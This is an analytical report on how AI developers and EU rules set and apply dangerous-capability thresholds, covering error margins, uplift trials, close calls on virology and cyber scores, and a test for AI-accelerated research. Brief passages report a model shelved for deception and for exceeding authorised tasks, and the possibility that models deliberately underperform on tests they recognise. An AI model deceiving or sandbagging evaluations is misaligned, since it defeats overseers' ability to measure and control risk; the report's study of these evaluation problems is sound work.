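Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework more explicitly separates its warning thresholds from its danger thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Early-warning tests have an alert threshold below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

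The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second, in February 2025, replaced these intervals with regular testing, and said that Google DeepMind might test more often or move the alert threshold if progress became too fast for the buffer. Neither version specifies the buffer's size.

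When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council then review the response. An alert alone does not classify the model as dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to apply the safeguards if it still couldn't tell, after further study, whether a model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework leaves such cases to the reviewers' judgement.

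The third version, in September 2025, defined some critical levels more directly in terms of risk. In the second version, a model reached the level for help with cyberattacks if it cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In the third, it must give enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. This is harder to test than a tenfold reduction, which researchers could at least try to measure in an experiment.

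### A required margin, and a line that is easy to measure

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, directly requires signatories to allow for error. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities. They must also apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

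The margin has to reflect three kinds of uncertainty: the model may improve after the assessment, for example through better tools; the assessment may be wrong because of weak elicitation; and the safeguards may fail. For the second, the Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but past accuracy is a practical way to choose it. If outsiders regularly score 10 points higher with a company's models than the company did in its own tests, a margin of 5 points is too small.

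The companies describe how they comply in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the AI Act and a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Both laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, either from the size of the model and its data or from its computers' running time. The European Commission's guidelines ask for an estimate accurate to within 30%, so a developer is unsure whether its model exceeds the EU threshold only if its estimate is between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵.

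Training compute is easy to measure because it is far removed from the risk itself. For example, the change of scaffold that nearly doubled Devstral-2's score on software tasks left its training compute the same. A fixed compute cutoff also corresponds to greater capability as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ operations to train can be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is well below the cutoff. A regulator can therefore be almost certain that a model has crossed the cutoff and still know little about whether it is dangerous.

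The AI Act partly allows for models that its threshold misclassifies. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore works as a screening test for which models need a closer look.

### Four points of comparison

| Rule | Is the line a number? | Stated allowance for error | Which way does doubt count? | Who can change the line? |
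|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | no, but the trigger for testing is | must be "sufficiently below"; no figure | towards crossed | the company |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | no test score; some numbers in definitions | none in general | depends on the threshold | the company |
| OpenAI, version 2 | only for indicative tests | results are a lower bound; no figure | left to judgement | the company |
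| Google DeepMind, version 3 | only for alert tests | buffer below the critical level; no figure | an alert leads to a closer look | the company |
| EU Code of Practice | the developer chooses measurable tiers | safety margin; no figure | towards caution | the company, for its own tiers |
| EU compute cutoff | yes, 10²⁵ operations | estimate within 30% | towards covered, unless the developer shows otherwise | the Commission |

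The companies all acknowledge in their capability rules that tests can be wrong, but none currently specifies by how much. The rules differ more in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Two companies with the same model and the same ambiguous results could reach opposite decisions if one must show that the model is safe and the other acts only if its committee is persuaded that the model is dangerous.

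The last column matters because a choice made after a result can raise the chance of a false pass. Suppose a company has two independent tests that each wrongly clear a dangerous model 5% of the time. If it can rely on whichever test clears the model, the chance of a false pass rises to almost 10%. Choosing between two wordings of a threshold has a similar effect. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before testing, which gives some protection, but its Safety Advisory Group is not bound by them.

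### The case against the policies, and the developers' reply

Critics object first that the thresholds are vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks whether a model reaches High in biology when it helps 0.01% of novices or when it helps all of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, that would be the difference between helping one of them and helping all 10,000. Testing can't settle which reading is correct, because the ambiguity is in the threshold's definition.

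Developers reply that a precise number could still be wrong. Anthropic had a precise buffer but couldn't establish it, and also found that lists of required safeguards were too rigid for models several generations away. This is a good argument against fixing numbers years in advance, but a less convincing one for omitting them from a decision about an existing model, when a company could state the success rate or share of novices it has in mind.

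Another objection is that having fewer levels loses detail. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, and the second removed Low and Medium because they had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the lower levels helped people compare capabilities on a scale from no danger to Critical. Two levels are enough for OpenAI to act on, but outsiders lose that detail unless OpenAI also publishes the scores.

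The most serious charge against developers is that they reword thresholds as their models approach them, and the timing is clear. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework as its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind changed its cyberattack level after Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the old one. Anthropic revised two of the four thresholds in its new policy between February and July 2026, one of them twice.

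Anthropic's changes to its policy have gone in both directions. In 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently into a checkpoint for more testing, because it had decided that the abilities it had described did not need ASL-3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated those safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to keep out some company insiders. Both changes made the policy easier to meet. But in March 2025 it had added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two, which gave it more thresholds to monitor.

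Developers also learn most about a threshold as they approach it. Nobody had to decide what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress until such a doubling seemed possible, and Anthropic says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A developer that rewords a threshold at that point may be correcting it in good faith, avoiding its requirements, or doing some of each, and readers can't tell which from the timing alone.

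Supporters of version 3.0 add that the old commitments were never as firm as they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI governance, considers it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

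Outsiders can check some of this themselves. Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety policy online with a list of changes, so anyone can ask whether a new model would have crossed a threshold as it was worded a year earlier. Whenever a company changes a threshold, it could report whether the model crosses it under both the old and the new wording. Readers would then know whether the model passed only because the wording changed.

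## What have developers decided when results fell close to a threshold?

Developers explain most of their close decisions in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. An early example is OpenAI's rating of how well GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could persuade people. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) recounts that, by thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, the model's spoken arguments were low risk, while its written ones "marginally" crossed from low to medium. OpenAI labelled persuasion as a whole Medium, and Samadi argues that such a label may reach the public more easily than the qualification. The rating had little practical effect, as OpenAI later dropped the Medium level because it had played no part in the company's decisions. Since 2025, close results have affected which safeguards a model gets.

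### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make weapons capable of mass harm.

Part of the evidence was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for the group with Claude Opus 4.

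Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic judged too close to the lower threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. It did rule out that need for Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70 times.

Anthropic gives no interval for these ratios and does not define the ± figures. If ±13% is the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for Claude Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 times, with about a 29% chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 times. If ±13% is the standard error of each average, the interval is 0.8 to 7.6 times and the chance is about 43%. Either way, Anthropic was right that the trial was inconclusive. The interpretation matters more for Claude Sonnet 4, whose chance of being above 2.8 times is about 0.5% under the first and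 20% under the second.

The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If those 8 to 10 people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and the model had performed the same, Claude Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86 times, which is above the threshold.

Other tests gave conflicting results. On one automated virology task, Claude Opus 4's best score in five attempts was 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as evidence for the capability. On a second, it scored 0.72, in a middle range that warranted further study. It beat experts on 17 of 33 knowledge questions, below the threshold of 27, but Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable.

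Anthropic had also made part of the decision before it saw these results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the stricter protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory and expected to need practice with them. It also says the company might return to the lower standard if Claude Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic therefore counted doubt as a reason to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as its policy then required, but a somewhat lower uplift score would probably have led to the same safeguards.

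### Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT Agent, mid-2025

At about the same time, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and released it, but planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies the model as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

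The scores did not clearly support classifying ChatGPT Agent as High. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors, all of which had scored above the human average. An outside review of the card, *ChatGPT Agent*, also concluded that the model performed much like o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classified as High.

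The first of those tests shows how easily a model's score can cross a threshold. OpenAI had previously reported a score of 43% for o3 with web browsing, one point above the median expert. After OpenAI removed more answers that o3 could have found online, o3 fell below the median. With 108 questions, the standard error is almost 5 points, so neither result was good evidence of whether o3 was above or below the median expert.

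The clearest gain was on a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which picked ten very hard questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If ChatGPT Agent were no better than o3, it would have had at most about a 5% chance of getting four or more right. But choosing questions because o3 fails them makes o3 look worse than it would on a fresh set.

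OpenAI argued for High on the grounds that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of it and that gains like these, which look minor in isolation, can together take a model over the threshold. This is a sound reason not to compare a model only with its predecessor. Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points and each new model gains 3 points. No single gain is distinguishable from noise, but after four of them the total is 12 points, almost three standard errors of the difference. But this argument doesn't establish where the threshold is, so OpenAI still had to judge which small step to act on.

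OpenAI was also unusually open about its error bars. It calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and warned that the intervals can be too narrow on small tests.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". The mitigations included refusals and systems that send suspicious requests to experts for review. OpenAI then gave the thinking version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification, again without definitive evidence.

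### A trial in a real laboratory

A written plan is weak evidence of what someone can do at a laboratory bench. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested laboratory performance directly (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human help. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

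The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

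The pass-or-fail outcome also didn't capture most of the progress that participants made. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps had a higher completion rate in the AI group than in the control group. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. So AI probably helped, though few people in either group got to the end.

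Both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62, just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its trial of Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's figure is a ratio of grades for written plans, while this one is a ratio of completion rates, and nobody has shown that equal ratios imply equal risk, so the result doesn't clear that model. The participants were also novices at prompting, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. By the time they published, in February 2026, developers had newer models to classify.

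### Claude Mythos Preview and a hundredth of a point

In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores for Claude Mythos Preview on two long virology tasks, each with a threshold of 0.80. A score above the threshold counts as "notable" and is one piece of evidence that the model could help with known biological weapons.

| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Line | 0.80 | 0.80 |
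| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the first task, Claude Mythos Preview scored above the threshold and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored below it. Anthropic gives no error for either score in the text of the card. If the standard error is 0.03, the probability that the true score is above the threshold is 63% for Claude Mythos Preview and 37% for Claude Opus 4.6, and there is about a 32% chance that the older model is actually better. Even with a standard error of 0.01, each model has a 16% chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold.

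If the task were a set of independent questions, each marked right or wrong, each model would need to answer about 3,200 of them before a difference of 0.02 equalled two standard errors. Showing by the same standard that a model scoring 0.81 is above 0.80 would take about 6,400 questions.

The scores also have a known upward bias. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, some without its safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test. If it had tested three equally capable snapshots, and each score had a standard error of 0.02, the highest would be about 0.017 too high on average, which is more than the whole margin. Anthropic chose the highest scores deliberately, to estimate the most that the model can do. That is reasonable when the concern is a false pass, but it makes the comparison between the two models harder to interpret, because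 a model with more snapshots has more chances at a high score.

Claude Opus 4's best score in five attempts on the first task was 0.83 in 2025, higher than Claude Mythos Preview's 0.81. Differences in how Anthropic ran the task or selected the best result are a more likely explanation than the older model being more capable.

The difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is therefore almost no evidence about whether one model has a capability that the other lacks. A score of 0.79 would also have led to the same decision about safeguards. Both models were well above the line on the second task, and Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It applied strong safeguards anyway, as it had for earlier models with similar abilities.

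Evidence from people was mixed. More than a dozen experts rated the model's usefulness from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, the grade at which Anthropic sees a meaningful signal of the capability. But in a trial of written laboratory protocols, people using the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic's threshold for notable performance was fewer than 1.8. The average is imprecise because that group had only 12 people, but all except two of their protocols contained at least four critical errors, so the result was not close to the threshold.

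Anthropic was more confident that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. It would have treated a grade of 4 from at least a third of the twelve experts as a warning sign, and none of them gave one. If a third of all such experts would have given a 4, the chance that none of twelve chosen at random would do so is only 0.8%. The wording of the threshold was a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of its policy, many models already gave "significant help" to the groups in question, and said it would probably revise the text.

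The most important decision about Claude Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release. Anthropic did this mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, not because of any of these thresholds, and stated that its safety policy had not required the decision.

### Astra, August 2026

Within days of seeing Astra's strong results on coding and cybersecurity tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day, 7 August. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The announcement contains no score or numerical threshold. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without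 human help, but OpenAI does not define "many".

OpenAI later explained that its assessment combined public and private benchmarks with expert judgement. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had gone from being unable to rule out the Critical level to classifying Astra as Critical. That took only weeks, but the uncertainty lasted longer in biology, where OpenAI had used precautionary language for both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic had been unsure about the threshold for known weapons since Claude Opus 4. This may be because a working attack on a real system directly proves the skill, while nobody can ethically let a novice try to make a biological weapon.

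### Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026

Anthropic became less confident that its models were below the threshold for novel weapons as the models improved. It found that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It put expanded safeguards on that model, restricting access to some kinds of biological research.

Anthropic again decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". That uncertainty still affected how the company protected the model, and it kept the same expanded safeguards.

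The judgement rested mainly on a few experts, who found the model weak at producing new ideas and at telling good plans from bad ones. Two of the three chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. In a separate exercise on a beneficial problem, two teams that included specialists competed with three teams of generalists, all using the model. The specialists did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that the model can partly replace rare expertise, which is what the threshold is about, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only five teams working on one problem.

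Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks. The second score is 0.07 lower than Claude Mythos Preview's, although Anthropic considers the newer model generally more capable. A change to another virology test gives some idea of how much such scores can vary for reasons unrelated to ability.

| Model | Old version of the test | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
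| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The update mostly concerned settings for how long a model thinks, and it reversed the order of the two models. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and both models score far above that test's threshold of 0.221. But a shift of the same size, 0.03 or 0.04, on the first virology task would easily have moved Claude Mythos Preview below 0.80.

On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to doubt a high score, but in biology Anthropic had used doubts about its tests as a reason to treat models as having crossed a threshold.

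### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A capability threshold would not have detected these problems because they concern how a model behaves.

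OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the formal findings from the system card. OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets the High threshold for improving AI itself. The findings include no probability or expression of doubt.

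That leaves open how far the models are from Critical in biology. According to Mowshowitz, they did slightly worse than before on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that either model should be labelled Critical but is not confident, partly because a model may deliberately do badly on a test it recognises. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

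### Did scores or judgement decide?

The table gives the cases for which the developers published enough detail to compare.

| Model and threshold | Result against the line | Error stated | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons | 2.53×; acceptable up to 2.8× | undefined ± on the averages, none on the ratio | crossed |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology | above some human scores, below others | intervals that may be too narrow | crossed |
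| Claude Mythos Preview, known weapons | 0.81 and 0.94; line at 0.80 | none in the text | crossed |
| Astra, cyberattacks | no score in the first announcement | none | crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, novel weapons | no expert gave the top grade | "some uncertainty" | not crossed, with extra safeguards |

Anthropic would almost certainly have made the same decisions about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview if their scores had fallen just on the other side of the threshold, which suggests that it relied more on judgement than on exact scores. The role of judgement is even clearer for ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI classified differently from o3 although most of their scores were similar. Scores still helped developers identify which models were close enough to a threshold to need a decision, and a large enough gap could clear a model, as with Claude Sonnet 4.

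Developers have good reason to use judgement here. The tests give conflicting results, many are now too easy, and a rule based on the first virology task alone would have separated two models on a difference that may be noise. But judgement is harder for outsiders to check, and its standards can shift over time. Anthropic acknowledged in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that its assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgements rather than easily interpreted results.

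Developers may also have treated uncertain models as having crossed a threshold partly because they could still release them with safeguards that they had ready or could soon build. None of these companies cancelled a release because it was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. They did hold back two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, but for other reasons. Astra is the best evidence that developers will also accept some disruption, since OpenAI paused part of its own work before it was sure.

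Leaving out the error did little harm where the developer applied the safeguards anyway. It can still mislead readers who compare models, since "above the benchmark" and "below the benchmark" suggest a difference between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 that results of 0.81 and 0.79 can't support. The omission is more serious when a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, because a mistake then means passing a model that has crossed it. For Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, "some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and readers would probably want different safeguards in the two cases.

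## How is a threshold on the pace of AI research judged?

A phrase like "some uncertainty" is even harder to interpret when the threshold concerns how fast AI is improving. Instead of testing one model, a developer has to compare two periods, each of which may contain only a few models, and then work out what caused the difference.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented example. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace, and that a substantial part of the speedup plausibly comes from automating research rather than from extra staff or computing power.

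### A doubling, and its cause

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In the policy's example, the baseline is ninefold growth in effective compute each year. Two years at that rate multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9, so the doubled pace is 81-fold growth in a year. Eighteen-fold growth would be only about 1.3 times the baseline pace.

The new pace must be double both the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. The second condition makes the threshold harder to meet if research is getting more difficult. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 14 index points a year to 7, and AI brings it back up to 14. AI has doubled the pace, but the company hasn't met the threshold, because 14 isn't double the earlier pace.

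Anthropic can therefore be unsure how much research has accelerated, what caused the acceleration, and whether the two together meet the threshold. Suppose its staff see a 60% chance that the pace has doubled and, if it has, a 20% chance that automation is the main cause. The chance of both is 12%, but the policy requires only that automation be a plausible main cause. If a 20% chance counts as plausible, the probability that Anthropic has met the threshold is 60%. Better measurements of the pace wouldn't settle whether a 20% chance is enough.

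### The slope test

Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The test uses Anthropic's own version of the public capability index, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The policy in force at the time, version 3.1, already gave a doubling as its example of dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic plots the scores of its own models against time, including only models that set a new company record. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic did this three times, using each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

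That range extends from just below a doubling to far above it. All three calculations also end at Claude Mythos Preview, so they are not independent evidence. If that model's score is too high, all three ratios are too high.

Anthropic estimated the error in each score by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The resulting error bar for Claude Mythos Preview was large, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. The error bar may still have been too small, because any two of the subsets share most of their benchmarks and so give similar scores. If the index were a plain average, scores from 80% subsets would vary only half as much as scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks. Anthropic's index is more complicated than an average, but it probably has the same problem.

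Anthropic also tried removing groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. The company considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

### Why the ratio is so unstable

An example shows how much the result depends on the breakpoint and the last score. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, and scores rise by one point a month until they reach 100. On that trend, the next model should score 102. The table gives the ratio of the slopes for three possible scores for that model, with the later line starting at the previous model or at either of the two before it.

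| Models on the later line | Ratio if the new model scores 102 | Ratio if it scores 104 | Ratio if it scores 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

If the new model scores 104, the pace has doubled by one calculation and risen by less than a third by another. Because the later line has only two models on it, an error of two points in the new score changes the ratio by 1.

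If each score has a standard error of $\sigma$ and the two models are a time $\Delta t$ apart, the standard error of the later slope is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

If each score has a standard error of one point and the two models are two months apart, the standard error of the slope is about 0.7 points a month. A measured ratio of 2.0 then has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4, even if the developer knows the earlier slope exactly. Waiting until there are four models spread over six months reduces the standard error to about 0.22 points a month, which is enough to distinguish a doubling from no change. But if the pace has doubled, those six months will contain a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace.

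The same is largely true of Anthropic's figures. The trend line through its earlier record-setting models rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. If Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, had been exactly on the line, the slope between the two models would be about 3.6 times the old one. If Claude Mythos Preview had then scored 3.5 points lower, the slope would have been 2.0 times the old one.

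For Claude Opus 4.7, which was back near the old line, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.4. That model was not included in the slope test because it scored lower than Claude Mythos Preview and so set no record. Counting only records is a sensible way to follow the best model available, but it tends to keep scores that are too high by chance and discard those that are too low.

### Did AI cause the bend?

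Anthropic concluded that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI, and gave four reasons. The most direct is that it could trace the gains to particular advances in human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is the reason it can least support in public, because the advances are secret, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi instead attributes Claude Mythos Preview's position above the trend to its extra size. That would also be evidence against automation as the cause, and would help explain why a later model returned to the trend.

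Anthropic also points out that the slope measures past progress. Any help from AI in building Claude Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show what the new model will do for research. Anthropic describes the test as a way to rule out acceleration when the slope hasn't changed, but for the same reason, a steady slope would rule out only a large speedup from earlier models, not one from the newest.

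Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who reported an average productivity gain of about four times compared with having no AI. The company argues that progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so a gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in overall progress. It estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one reported.

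A simple formula for this is

$$M = u^{\varepsilon}$$

where $u$ is the speed-up of the researchers' work, $M$ is the speed-up of overall progress, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If it takes a 40-fold gain to double the pace, the elasticity is about 0.19. The system card doesn't state a value, and the answer depends heavily on it.

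| Speed-up of researchers' work | Overall, elasticity 0.19 | Overall, elasticity 0.4 | Overall, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| 40× | 2.0× | 4.4× | 6.3× |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold speed-up would bring overall progress close to the doubling threshold, which implies an elasticity a little under 0.5. But it questions the survey figure and guesses, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as having the staff work about 1.55 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, that gives an overall speed-up of about 1.2. So Redwood Research and Anthropic disagree about both inputs but reach similar answers, well below 2. Combining Anthropic's fourfold figure with Redwood Research's elasticity would put the company roughly at the threshold.

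The last of the four reasons is that major discoveries attributed to the model in early reports proved less significant when Anthropic investigated them. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect, since it checked only claims that the model had done something impressive and would have missed contributions that nobody noticed. Many modest contributions could also add up to a large acceleration, even if none is a discovery.

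Anthropic based the decision mainly on its daily experience with the model, rather than on any of the four. The model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to staff and watching how they worked. As an example, the card describes a user asking whether Anthropic's software interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model answered yes, then changed its answer to no and quoted outdated documentation from memory. When the user told it to run a test, the result showed that the first answer was correct.

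Outside testing gave a more favourable picture. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that the work would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. However, it was a single task with quick, clear feedback, which much of AI research lacks. The model was also short of time and might have done better with more.

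These observations bear more on whether the model could replace researchers than on whether it could double the pace of AI research. Anthropic argues that a doubling would probably require either very broad abilities or obvious, extreme strength in some core area of research. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic also asked 18 people about the strengths and limits of Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Respondents said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its work and judging which ideas were good.

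One in 18 is the share of respondents who thought the model could do the job, not a 6% probability that it can. Respondents may have used the model for different work or had different standards in mind. Entry-level replacement is a much lower bar than replacing the whole research staff, so a clear "no" would be good evidence against full substitution. It would be weaker evidence against a doubling in the pace of research, which might come from a model that does one part of the work extremely fast.

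Anthropic had run a similar survey of 16 staff for Claude Opus 4.6, and the survey was the main evidence on automated research in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer available on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw almost no chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put the chance at 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

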